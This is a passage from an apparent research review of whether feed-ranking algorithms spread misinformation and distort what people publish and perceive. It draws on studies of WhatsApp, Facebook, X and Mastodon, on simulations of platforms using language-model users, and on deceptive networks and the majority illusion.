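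Displayed popularity therefore mattered at least as much as position, although the researchers exaggerated the differences between the counts to make them noticeable. A platform that stopped ranking but kept showing like counts would still steer people towards popular articles. The experiment measured clicks on news reports, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of sharing falsehoods.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated the Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 to separate what people see from how they react. In the simulation, accuracy prompts reduced retweeting slightly and did not change how far audiences split into separate camps. A chronological feed also reduced retweeting, but people spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the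 camps overlapped more.

The researchers conclude that changing what people see improves the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond. This is reasonable for the three changes they simulated, two of which were mild attempts to influence behaviour. But their data recorded only retweets, so they had to use the model to infer what people saw. They also did not measure the accuracy of the debate, which accuracy prompts are meant to improve.

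People's reasons for sharing false posts don't fully explain how many people see them. Ceylan and Wood cite a Facebook figure that 38% of views of misinformation come after two shares. The other 62% come earlier in the chain, where views depend more on whom people follow and what the platform shows them. A supersharer's followers could see very different numbers of false stories in a ranked feed than in a chronological one.

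## Does misinformation spread where nothing is ranked?

WhatsApp shows the messages in a chat in the order people send them, and a message reaches a new chat only when somebody passes it on. Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, shows posts newest first. If misinformation spreads widely on services like these, ranking isn't necessary for it to spread.

### Forwarded rumours

Fortune (2019) reported that rumours of child abductions spread through WhatsApp led to mob lynchings in India. Such cases show that falsehoods can do terrible harm without a ranked feed, but they don't show how common such falsehoods are. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so researchers who want to count falsehoods in private groups have to ask users for their messages.

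*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) draws on more than 5 million messages from 5,953 groups, donated by 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. About 74,000 were viral, meaning that people had forwarded them at least five times. The researchers identified 401 messages as misinformation, fewer than one in 10,000 of the donated messages. This is a minimum, because it excludes falsehoods in unlabelled messages.

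Viral messages may be less accurate than the rest. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) covers 401 private groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. In the Indian and Indonesian groups, political and religious messages were more likely than others to go viral, and they often contained misinformation.

WhatsApp does not rank messages, so a rumour there depends on people forwarding it. During Brazil's 2018 election, a fact-checking project invited people to send in suspicious WhatsApp messages and received about 100,000. Burgos's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* describes a typical false one. It presented a real photograph of voting machines, out of context, as proof of fraud against Jair Bolsonaro, and included an appeal for everyone to share it.

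People can copy a video from a ranked platform into a chat, so ranking may indirectly help some WhatsApp rumours spread, but it probably doesn't account for all of them. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites a study that found falsehoods on WhatsApp that were not on Twitter during India's 2019 election, though some could have come from YouTube or Facebook.

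To test what this material does to people, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, asked some Brazilian WhatsApp users to go without images and videos on the app before an election. *Does reducing exposure to image and video content on messaging apps*, the team's summary for NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that these users remembered fewer of the false rumours then circulating, by 0.38 standard deviations. But they were no less likely to believe the rumours, and no less polarized. The experiments on Facebook had much the same result, so the lack of a measurable effect on beliefs isn't unique to ranked feeds.

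### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp has no ranking to adjust, so it tried to slow rumours by limiting forwarding. In July 2018 it let users forward a message to at most 20 chats at once, and tested a limit of five in India. It extended the limit of five to everyone in January 2019. The company said this reduced forwarding by 25%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops* (2020). In April 2020 it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time. Two weeks later it announced a 70% fall in such messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020).

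These figures count all forwarded messages, true and false. Poynter (2019) reported on a study at Brazil's Federal University of Minas Gerais that found the five-chat limit less effective against viral hoaxes than people had hoped. This may be because a rumour can still spread quickly under the limit. If one person in each chat forwards it to five more chats, it enters 3,125 new chats at the fifth step. With a limit of one, it would enter only one new chat at each step.

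### Low-quality news on Mastodon and Telegram

For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected more than 10 million posts that linked to news sites. The posts came from seven platforms, mostly in January 2024. The researchers used experts' ratings of the sites and compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, so differences in follower counts could not affect the result. A user's links to the lowest-rated sites got about 7% more likes and reposts than the same user's links to the highest-rated ones.

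The pattern appeared on all seven platforms and was particularly strong on Mastodon. A separate sample from Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, showed similar results. Bluesky, which resembles X, also showed the pattern but is a less clear test because its users can choose ranked feeds.

The high-quality links in this study are ordinary news, whereas the true stories in Vosoughi and colleagues' study of Twitter were claims that somebody had doubted. The gap is also much smaller, at 7% instead of 70%, though the two figures measure different things. Much of it arises because links to well-known outlets such as The New York Times and Reuters got weak responses, not because links to the worst sites got unusually strong ones. High-quality news still received far more engagement in total, because people posted many more links to it.

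X was the only platform with view counts. A user's lower-quality links also got more views, but the association between link quality and views was about a fifth as strong as the one between link quality and engagement. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X's algorithm may have shown such links to fewer people, or that the people who repost them have few followers.

The results from WhatsApp, Telegram and Mastodon show that misinformation can spread without ranking, but ranking could still increase its spread on platforms that use it. Comparing WhatsApp with Facebook can't settle whether it does, because the two differ in too many other ways. In 2020, for example, Facebook could demote a post that fact-checkers had rated false, whereas WhatsApp could not read its users' messages. The experiments that turned ranking off for some users of a single platform are better evidence of its effect.

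### How a network spreads posts by itself

Without ranking, a post's reach depends on who is connected to whom, and people tend to connect with others like themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of users would pass on a certain rumour and that 20 people see each post. If connections were random, an average of one of those 20 would pass it on, which is just enough to keep it spreading. If the people who like such rumours tend to follow each other, perhaps 20% of their contacts, or four people per post, would pass it on. By the third step, 64 people would be passing it on instead of one, even though the share of all users willing to do so is still 5%.

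Audiences are also very unequal in size. In 2020 the average Facebook page had about 18,000 followers but the median page had only 859, according to *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). The median American user had 273 friends, and nobody could have more than 5,000. An ordinary user would therefore need a cascade of reshares to reach the millions of people that a large page can reach with one post.

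### A billion posts on Facebook

González-Bailón and colleagues measured both routes as part of the 2020 election project with Meta. Their data covered about 1 billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and the start of February 2021. They had detailed records for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of those posts false.

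| Posts with at least 100 reshares | All | Rated false |
|---|---|---|
| Most common source | Pages (about 54%) | Individual users (89%) |
| Average number of reshares | 919 | 682 |
| Page posts that reached 100,000 views | 24.4% | 10.6% |
| Users' posts that reached 100,000 views | 8.2% | 2.7% |

Most posts that spread widely did so because a page broadcast them. False posts relied more on long chains of individual users. They also spread more slowly than other posts with the same number of reshares, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues had found that falsehoods spread faster on Twitter. The researchers estimated from a separate panel of volunteers that about 1% of users did most of the resharing of false posts.

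They think the main reason for these long chains was a gap in Facebook's rules. Facebook reduced the visibility of pages and groups that repeatedly posted falsehoods, but at the time it did not apply this penalty to individual users. The fact-checks may also explain some of the slow spread, because Facebook demoted posts it labelled false.

Moderation seems to have had a large effect. Daily views of widely reshared false posts fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the election, fell again, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew its emergency measures. Interest in political rumours should have been growing before the election, so Facebook's actions are the most likely cause of the first fall. The academics asked Meta for more details of these measures but did not get them.

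At the time, Facebook's ranking mainly ordered posts from sources people had chosen, but it still affected which posts they noticed and could reshare. González-Bailón and colleagues say they can't separate the ranking's effect from the effects of the network and moderation.

The study also shows that research measuring untrustworthy sources misses most false posts that start with ordinary users. Only about 16,000 of the 114,000 false posts counted as coming from an untrustworthy source, because that label does not apply to individual users. The estimate that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw has the same limitation.

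### Simulated users who follow each other

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform to watch a network form from the beginning. A language model simulated each of the 500 users, using a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow somebody.

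The platform that Larooij and Törnberg describe as having no recommendation algorithm used a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the software chose these posts because they had attracted many reposts. Larooij and Törnberg tested six changes, and only one, which they call "chronological", replaced this ranking with date order.

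Three familiar problems appeared on the standard platform:

- About 92% of follows linked users on the same political side.
- A tenth of users had 75–80% of all the followers.
- More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, though the correlations were weak (0.11 and 0.09).

When posts appeared in date order, the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, where 0 means everyone has the same number and 1 means one person has them all. Political segregation did not fall, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

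Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from how social networks grow, not mainly from algorithms. Their results support this for segregation. But ranking caused much of the inequality in attention in their model, because it gave popular posts more exposure, which made them even more popular.

None of the other changes solved all three problems. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced partisan users' advantage and lowered the share of follows between users on the same side to about 87%, but it made attention slightly more unequal. Making popular posts less prominent spread attention somewhat more evenly. Showing users more posts from the other party, hiding follower and repost counts, and hiding biographies each had little effect. The simulation is evidence about distortion but not about misinformation, because it did not track whether posts were true.

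### Can language models stand in for people?

A language model that has been told it is a Republican may follow other Republicans more predictably than a real Republican would. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other language models, but all three could share this bias. Their finding that showing posts in date order helps partisan users also fits poorly with evidence from X, where Milli and colleagues found more partisan political posts in the ranked feed than in the date-ordered one.

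*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports a more encouraging test. Its 13,835 simulated users reacted to real posts from X, and adding verified news to their feeds made them engage with news more. A comparable experiment with people found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. But the simulation tested immediate reactions, whereas Larooij and Törnberg's results depend on whom users follow over thousands of steps. Pisani and colleagues cite research in which language models predicted the results of survey experiments about as accurately as human forecasters, but overestimated the size of the effects. Simulated users can therefore help researchers choose which ideas to test on people, but they don't reliably predict how large an effect will be.

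### When ranking could affect quality

In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated much simpler users, who followed fixed rules. The researchers varied both the ranking and the platform's architecture, meaning the connections through which posts can travel. On the Reddit-like platform, users saw only posts in groups they had joined. On the Twitter-like one, they saw posts from accounts they followed. The Facebook-like one combined friends, groups and pages, and on the TikTok-like one every post could reach everybody.

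Each post had a quality score from −1 to 1, and feeds showed either the newest or the most reshared posts first.

| Platform design | Average quality seen, newest first | Average quality seen, most reshared first | Posts that anyone saw, newest first | Posts that anyone saw, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Facebook-like | 0.41 | 0.48 | 8.8% | 5.0% |
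| Twitter-like | 0.42 | 0.48 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| TikTok-like | 0.38 | 0.03 | 16.9% | 0.2% |

Ranking slightly improved quality on the Facebook- and Twitter-like platforms because users reshared only posts that met their own standards, so popular posts had already been filtered by users. On the TikTok-like platform, posts reached everyone directly rather than through contacts. The earliest posts collected reshares, stayed at the top and crowded out later ones. Their quality depended on chance, and average quality ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 across ten runs.

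These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The simulated users never reshared a post below their standards, whereas Mosleh and colleagues found that real users respond slightly more to low-quality links. Ranking by reshares would promote falsehoods on a Twitter-like platform too if people prefer them. The real TikTok personalizes its feeds and keeps adding new videos, so early posts cannot dominate in the same way. The Reddit-like platform had only 2,000 connections for 10,000 users. If each connection was one user's membership of one group, at least 8,000 users belonged to none, and there was almost nothing to rank.

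Saeed and colleagues conclude that changing a platform's architecture may do more for quality than changing its algorithm. Yet on their TikTok-like platform, just switching to date order raised average quality from 0.03 to 0.38. A more cautious reading is that ranking matters most when the software can choose from everybody's posts, not only those of a user's contacts, as it increasingly can on Facebook and X.

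### Separating exposure from engagement

Even when the network stays the same, ranking can change which of its connections matter. Pisani and colleagues' model of the Italian debate on Twitter shows how. In simplified form, it predicts how often a user will retweet a politician or news outlet:

expected retweets = posts seen × share from that account × chance of retweeting each one

Suppose a user sees 200 posts in a month, 10% of them from one politician, and retweets 5% of that politician's posts. The expected number of retweets is 1. If ranking raises the politician's share to 20%, the expected number doubles to 2, although the user likes the politician no more than before. Someone who saw only the retweets might mistake the increase for growing demand.

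In the simulated chronological feed, users saw posts only from accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often each account posted. Audiences overlapped more under this feed in every simulation when all users had it, and in 86% of simulations when only 10% did. In the model, ranking seems to have concentrated users' attention on accounts that similar people favoured.

Larooij and Törnberg found no such fall in segregation, but they measured it by whom users followed, while Pisani and colleagues measured it by whose posts users retweeted. Showing posts in date order spread attention more evenly in both simulations. Pisani and colleagues' result is somewhat uncertain because their model reproduced the real debate's month-to-month changes in segregation only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61). The model also could not represent users who began retweeting someone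 new.

### How easily do people change whom they follow?

Adding reliable accounts to people's networks might reduce the influence of unreliable ones. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) tested this on X in February 2025. They bought ads aimed at American followers of five large accounts that had spread false health claims. In the ads, they asked people to follow either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, or Those Nerdy Girls, a team of scientists who explain health research.

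X showed the ads 28,582 times, and people clicked 1.04% of the time. The most successful ad, which encouraged people to "break the bubble" by following the CDC, had a click rate of 1.56%. X's data restrictions prevented the researchers from counting the CDC's new followers. Those Nerdy Girls shared their own follower list, which showed three new followers from about 14,500 ad views.

People ignore most advertisements, so this result is weak evidence that they would resist other ways of changing their networks. Kurek and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people rarely unfollow accounts that spread health misinformation, which is better evidence that these connections last. But networks change when new accounts keep appearing in people's feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues found when they switched some users to X's ranked feed.

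## Do algorithms change what gets published?

Clementson argues that ranking changes what people post as well as what spreads, because it acts as a "selection environment" in which people who post regularly learn what succeeds and write more of it.

If this is right, ranking could do serious harm even though turning it off for some users barely changed their beliefs. But those experiments couldn't have detected this kind of harm, so the argument needs separate evidence. It holds only if ranking changes which posts get rewarded, posters respond to those rewards, and enough of them respond to change what gets published.

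### An editor with two headlines

Suppose a newspaper can give a story a plain headline or an angry one. In this hypothetical example, the plain headline would reach 100,000 people whether everyone had a chronological feed or a ranked one. The angry headline would reach 90,000 people if everyone had a chronological feed, because fewer readers would pass it on, but 150,000 if everyone had a ranked feed.

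Suppose researchers move 1% of users to a chronological feed. The angry headline still reaches about 149,400 people, so the editor still chooses it, and both groups see it. Comparing the groups therefore can't show that the editor chose it because of ranking.

In this example, the editor would switch to the plain headline only if more than 83% of readers had chronological feeds. The same reasoning applies to the law Australia passed in November 2026, which will let users opt out of ranked feeds. If few do, publishers will have little reason to write differently, and the users who opt out will still read posts written for ranked feeds.

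### Learning from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) looked for signs that users respond to rewards such as likes and shares. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. When someone's outraged tweets drew twice the usual number of likes and shares, they expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets got.

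The data give little reason to expect increases of this size to accumulate every day, which would double a user's outrage in about a month. Feedback had a smaller effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. It also had a smaller effect on people in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common anyway.

In two experiments with 120 people each, the researchers tested whether likes change what people post. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes their choice received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more and more often. In the second, neutral tweets earned more likes for half of the participants, who learned to choose those instead. This suggests that people can learn to post either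 kind of tweet, depending on which is rewarded. However, the researchers had told participants to collect likes, so the experiments can't show how much people care about likes without that instruction.

None of this research varied the ranking. Ranking is relevant because it affects how many people see a post and therefore how many can like it. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed favoured angry posts. Users would still learn some of the same lessons from likes without ranking, since on Mastodon too, a user's links to low-quality news tended to get more likes.

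### Publishers and parties after 2018

People posting on Facebook told the company that its ranking was changing what they wrote. In autumn 2018, months after Facebook began to give more weight to comments and reshares, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes his example, a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

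Facebook's researchers heard much the same from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these got the most engagement and "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

All these people had a motive to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties that have turned nasty would rather blame an algorithm than themselves. But they complained privately to a company that could check their claims against its own data, and Facebook's data scientists took them seriously enough to warn of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

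Outside data only partly support the parties. The analytics firm Sotrender examined the public posts of Poland's main parties for a Washington Post report that also ran in Stars and Stripes (2021). Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well, but afterward negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, which suggests that the rewards did change. The evidence on what the parties themselves posted is less clear. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the political conflict took place elsewhere. Facebook's report also didn't name the party whose posts became 80% negative, so the Polish figures neither confirm nor refute its account.

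Similar evidence of changing rewards came from the United States. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) describes a study of local party pages, which found that engagement with Republican pages had risen by autumn 2018 on Facebook but not on Twitter. A general surge of interest in Republicans is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the researchers say they can't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

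The mix of posts can also change without anyone learning what the algorithm rewards, if accounts whose posts already suit it grow faster than the rest. Poland's far-right Confederation party, founded in late 2018, had 664,000 Facebook followers by 2021, more than any other Polish party. Its head of social media called Facebook's software a "hate algorithm" but thought the party was "good with emotional messages", and gave Facebook 70% of the credit for the party's entry into parliament.

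### Newspapers that changed their posts

Newspapers allow a better test, because their print editions show what they would publish if no algorithm ranked their stories. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to favour high-quality news. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) compared what German newspapers posted on Facebook with what they printed. These changes improved the supply of political news on Facebook. The papers' posts about substantive political issues increased by about 30% relative to print and covered a wider range of parties.

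In the working paper *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) used the same comparison to study a later change. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in feeds. Shen matched American newspapers' Facebook posts to the print headlines of the same articles and scored each post and headline for political slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress tend to use.

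Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with an extra 0.71 points of difference between the print and Facebook versions, compared with 0.41 in the three weeks afterwards. The number of posts and their emotional tone didn't change. Average views per post fell by 27% but engagement per view did not fall, which suggests that Facebook had changed what it showed while readers' preferences stayed the same.

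Shen concludes that ranking had been making newspapers' online headlines more slanted. In a model built on these data, Facebook's algorithm makes the reward for slant almost three times what readers' preferences alone would produce. Removing this extra reward in the model would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online.

The results support the narrower conclusion that newspapers seem to have responded to ranking by rewriting their print headlines less for Facebook, which did not make them more neutral. When a print headline was slanted, the Facebook version was more slanted after the announcement than before, because it stayed closer to the print wording. Each point of slant in print went with 0.34 points on Facebook before the announcement and 0.62 after.

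The slant score is also crude. In an example from Shen, the print headline of a New York Times article, "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", scores 0. The online headline, "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", scores −7.17, far to the left, although few readers would find it more partisan. The study includes at most eleven newspapers, too few for its margins of error to be reliable. The effect had also shrunk by the fourth week.

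*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that 40 news organisations did not post less news when Facebook reduced its visibility, although reactions to their posts fell by 78% over those years. Reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. Established publishers evidently have reasons to post that don't depend on the attention they get on Facebook, so ranking may affect how they present stories more than how many they publish.

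### How a false post can earn money

Money gives people another reason to write whatever gets attention. Facebook's parent company took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it by selling its users' attention to advertisers. People who post can earn a share of advertising money by luring readers to websites that carry adverts, or by collecting bonuses that the platform pays for popular posts.

These payments also reward some good content. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for engagement and can put effort into quality, tricks such as clickbait, or both. In the model, posts with more tricks also tend to have higher quality. That may describe a newspaper that puts a misleading headline above a good article, but it doesn't describe a page that invents its news.

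Hours after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Facebook users were spreading a hoax that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that deports people, was paying for tips. A page called NO Filter Seeking Truth wrote that ICE was "allegedly offering $750 per illegal immigrant." *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it's also offering bonuses for viral content* (Silverman, 2025) used the hoax to explain how Facebook's payments to creators could reward falsehood. The company was expanding a programme that pays creators according to views and engagement. A hoax can increase both when people who believe it share it or people who doubt it comment on it.

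This page couldn't collect such a bonus because Facebook had already barred it from earning money, according to *Facebook Boosts Viral Content as It Drops Fact-Checking*, a commentary on the story. Silverman worried that Meta was ending fact-checking in the United States, removing a check on pages like this one, just as it prepared to open the payments to many more people.

Silverman also found 95 pages that regularly posted made-up headlines to attract engagement. Indicator reports that they had more than 7.7 million followers in total. After Silverman asked about the pages, Meta removed 81 of them for using fake accounts or falsely presenting themselves as American. Creators of all kinds earned over $2 billion on Facebook in 2024, according to Tubefilter, a trade publication about online video. That total doesn't show how much went to hoaxes, but it shows the programme was large enough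 to attract people seeking to profit from them.

### Forty-nine deceptive networks

The best data on people who post about politics for profit come from the 2020 election project with Meta. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 49 groups that Meta had removed for misleading people about who they were. Meta classified 13 as political and 36 as financially motivated. Sixteen of the financially motivated groups came from the Balkans and eleven from South Asia.

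Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of the users reached. These are their audiences among American adults on Facebook, in millions:

| Network | Aim | Saw the network's own posts | Saw other accounts' reshares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge, United States | Political | 1.3 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| A group in Kosovo | Financial | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| A third network | Financial | 0.5 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

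(Some people saw both kinds of post, so the columns add up to more than the total.)

The Kosovo group took over a comedy page and ran six fake accounts. From June to October 2020, it posted memes and links to websites that copied articles from Fox News. Groups of this kind usually earned money when people clicked through to such sites, but Appel and colleagues don't report this group's earnings. People with no connection to the group reshared its posts hundreds of thousands of times.

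Rally Forge, by contrast, was a marketing firm working for the conservative non-profit Turning Point USA. Its staff ran fake profiles posing as ordinary Americans with a range of backgrounds and opinions. According to Meta, it also spent about $1.15 million on Facebook adverts, possibly over a longer period than the study covers. Most of its audience still came from unpaid reshares by strangers.

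Only 5.7% of the Facebook users who saw any network's posts reshared them, but those reshares multiplied the largest networks' audiences. The networks paid to promote posts only 0.6% of the time.

It is unclear whether Facebook's ranking helped deceptive networks. Appel and colleagues returned to experiments that had given some volunteers a chronological feed and removed reshares for others. Both groups saw fewer posts from deceptive networks, but they also used Facebook less. Too few volunteers had encountered the networks for the researchers to tell whether the drop came from the changed feed itself or from lower use. The study also covers only networks that Meta caught, so it may miss those that hid better.

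These networks show that profit alone can bring people into political posting. A group in Kosovo with no stake in an American election found political posts useful for getting clicks. The profit-seeking networks devoted about a third of their Facebook posts to politics and social issues, and together they reached 27.7 million people, compared with 15.3 million for the politically motivated networks.

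### When posts cost almost nothing to make

Generative AI, software that produces text, images and video on request, cuts the cost of making a post in this business. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a page earns $1 per 1,000 views. A video that takes $10 worth of somebody's time needs 10,000 views to break even, but one that costs 5 cents to generate needs only 50. At that price, a poster can publish hundreds of versions and make more of whichever one the algorithm promotes, instead of having to guess what will get a reaction.

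Recommendations are especially useful to someone working this way because they can bring an audience to an account with no followers. If feeds showed only followed accounts, the poster would first have to persuade people to follow the account or reshare its videos.

Science Feedback's measurements from October 2025 imply that misleading posts with AI-generated images or video made up roughly 6% of what people saw on TikTok about health, war, politics and similar topics, and a little over 2% on YouTube. Both figures cover four European countries and leave out AI-generated posts that were accurate or merely silly.

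Most TikTok views come from recommendations, so the algorithm probably delivered most of this content, but that doesn't show that it favoured AI-generated posts over others on the same subjects. The figures also don't show who made money. Creators may earn bonuses and the platform sells the advertising either way, which leaves Meta with mixed incentives. Tubefilter has reported that Meta expects human creators to share its platforms with "AI content mills".

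### Is ranking only the means of delivery?

An alternative explanation is that these incentives come from advertising and competition for attention. As long as advertisers pay for attention, people will publish whatever attracts it, and ranking is only the latest way to deliver that attention. The Kosovo group fits this explanation well, since it earned money from clicks and its posts spread mostly through other people's reshares.

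Facebook's own decisions fit it too. One reason for the 2018 change was that users were commenting and sharing less, which the company saw as a threat to its business. In spring 2020 it stopped giving extra weight to posts about health and civic issues that were likely to be passed down a chain of reshares, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would not do so if it significantly reduced engagement. On this view, advertising shaped the ranking, and the ranking then shaped the posts. (Zuckerberg has called it illogical to accuse Facebook of promoting anger for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear next to angry posts. But advertisers can dislike such posts and still pay for the time that people spend on them.)

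But ranking seems to do more than deliver posts, because changing it has affected what people publish even while the advertising business stayed the same. After Facebook changed its ranking, German newspapers posted more political news, and American ones seem to have rewritten their headlines less. Advertising explains the behavior of political parties even less well. They wanted votes, not advertising revenue, yet some said the ranking had made them more negative.

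The evidence that algorithms change what gets published is strongest for topic choice and headline wording. The evidence that they affect hostility comes mainly from what publishers and political parties told Facebook, and from experiments on likes. Nobody has yet counted the false posts that the same people published before and after a ranking change.

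## Why do feeds give a false picture of what other people think?

A feed can mislead people about public opinion even if every post in it is sincere and accurate. Suppose 95 of a village's 100 residents want to keep its library and 5 want to close it. If those 5 post about it every day and the others hardly mention it, someone who judges by their feed will think the village wants to close the library.

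The false impression in this example arises because some people post more than others. It can also arise because some people have far more followers than others, and because ranking favours posts that draw strong reactions. Readers may also misjudge the posts they do see.

### A few people post most of the politics

The median American adult on Twitter never tweeted about national politics in the year to June 2019, and 69% did so once at most, according to the Pew Research Center (2019). In Pew's sample of 1.1 million tweets by 2,427 people, 10% of users posted 97% of the political tweets. Posting on other subjects is uneven too, but less so. In a later Pew study reported by Social Media Today, about 25% of users produced 97% of all tweets.

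The people who post most are not a representative sample of the public. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) found that the most polarized Americans post the most about politics on both Facebook and X. It also found that fewer people posted about politics in 2024 than in 2020. On X, Democrats posted most in 2020 and strong Republicans posted most in 2024, so a reader could have mistaken a change in who was posting for a change in what Americans thought. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) also found that more active Twitter users tended to hold more extreme views.

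Frequent commenters also tend to be more hostile. In *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, the most active 1% of commenters were more often uncivil and hateful than the least active 40%. The differences were fairly small, so the number of comments these people write probably matters more than how hostile each one is. In *Distorting Prism of Social Media*, Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021) compared real comments on news organisations' Facebook posts with comments that a representative sample of Americans wrote about the same posts. They concluded that online comments are toxic partly because of who chooses to comment.

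### When well-connected people hold a rare view

An opinion can also look common because the people who hold it have many friends or followers. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) uses the term "majority illusion" for the extreme case, in which most of a person's contacts hold a view that few people hold overall.

In an invented network of 15 people, Anna, Bela and Carl hold a rare view and the other 12 don't. Each of the 12 is friends with two of these three and with one other person among the 12. Anna, Bela and Carl aren't friends with each other, and they have eight friends each. Only 20% of the network holds the view, but each of the other 12 sees it in two of their three friends.

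Now suppose that Anna, Bela and Carl drop the view and three of the 12 take it up, one from each group of four who share the same two well-connected friends. No two of these three are friends. Of the remaining nine, six now have no friend with the view, and three have one such friend out of three. Anna, Bela and Carl each see it in two of their eight friends. Nobody sees a majority any more, although the friendships and the number of people who hold the view haven't changed. Lerman and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with 14 people.

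In the original arrangement, the 15 people's lists of friends have 60 entries in total, and 24 of these are Anna, Bela or Carl. So 40% of the entries are people who hold a view that only 20% of the network holds. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, give a general formula for platforms where people can follow someone who doesn't follow them back:

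share of follows that go to people with the view − share of people with the view = covariance ÷ average number of followers

The covariance measures how much holding the view goes along with having many followers. In the example, the covariance is 0.8 and the average number of friends is 4. Dividing 0.8 by 4 gives 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If people who hold the view had fewer followers than average, the covariance would be negative and the view would look rarer than it is.

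Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which a few had a great many contacts. When only 5% of people held a view, 60–80% could see it in most of their contacts. In a real network of political blogs, a view held by 20% of the blogs could look like the majority view to 60–70% of them. The illusion was strongest when well-connected people mostly had poorly connected contacts. The researchers chose which people or blogs held the view, so these figures show what is possible but not how often it happens.

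Alipourfard and colleagues tested the idea on 1,153 popular Twitter hashtags and found that 865 were more common among the accounts people followed than among all users. For example, 3.1% of users had used #ferguson, from the protests after a police officer killed Michael Brown in 2014, but 12.1% of the accounts that the average user followed had used it. Some other hashtags, including #oscars, looked less common than they were.

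The calculation used only who followed whom and who had used each hashtag, so ranking did not directly cause the error. It also counted each account once, no matter how often the account used the hashtag. Unequal posting may still explain some of the result, since people who post a lot have more chances to use any hashtag and probably have more followers. A hashtag also identifies the topic someone is discussing without showing their opinion of it.

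### How much of the error would remain in date order?

A chronological feed doesn't correct for unequal posting. If someone follows 50 accounts, and one posts 49 times a day while the others post once, that one account fills half the feed. Pisani and colleagues built this imbalance into their simulated chronological feed.

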